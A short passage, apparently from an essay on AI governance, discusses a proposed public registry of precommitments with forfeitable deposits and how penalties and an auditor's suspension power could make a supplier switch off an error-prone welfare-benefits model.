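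Clear thresholds could still make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to prevent a shared disaster, and contributions collapsed when people didn't know how much was needed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies say in advance what they would do if particular things happened. They could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act.

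A penalty must be larger than what the supplier would lose by complying. If switching off the benefits model for a month would cost its supplier $3 million, the threat of losing a $2 million deposit would not persuade it to stop, but $5 million might, if someone independent counted the errors. The welfare agency has no rival for its claimants, but its director may answer to a minister who has already spent the expected savings. Parliament could therefore let the national auditor suspend the model after two bad months, and require the minister to give public reasons before restarting it.
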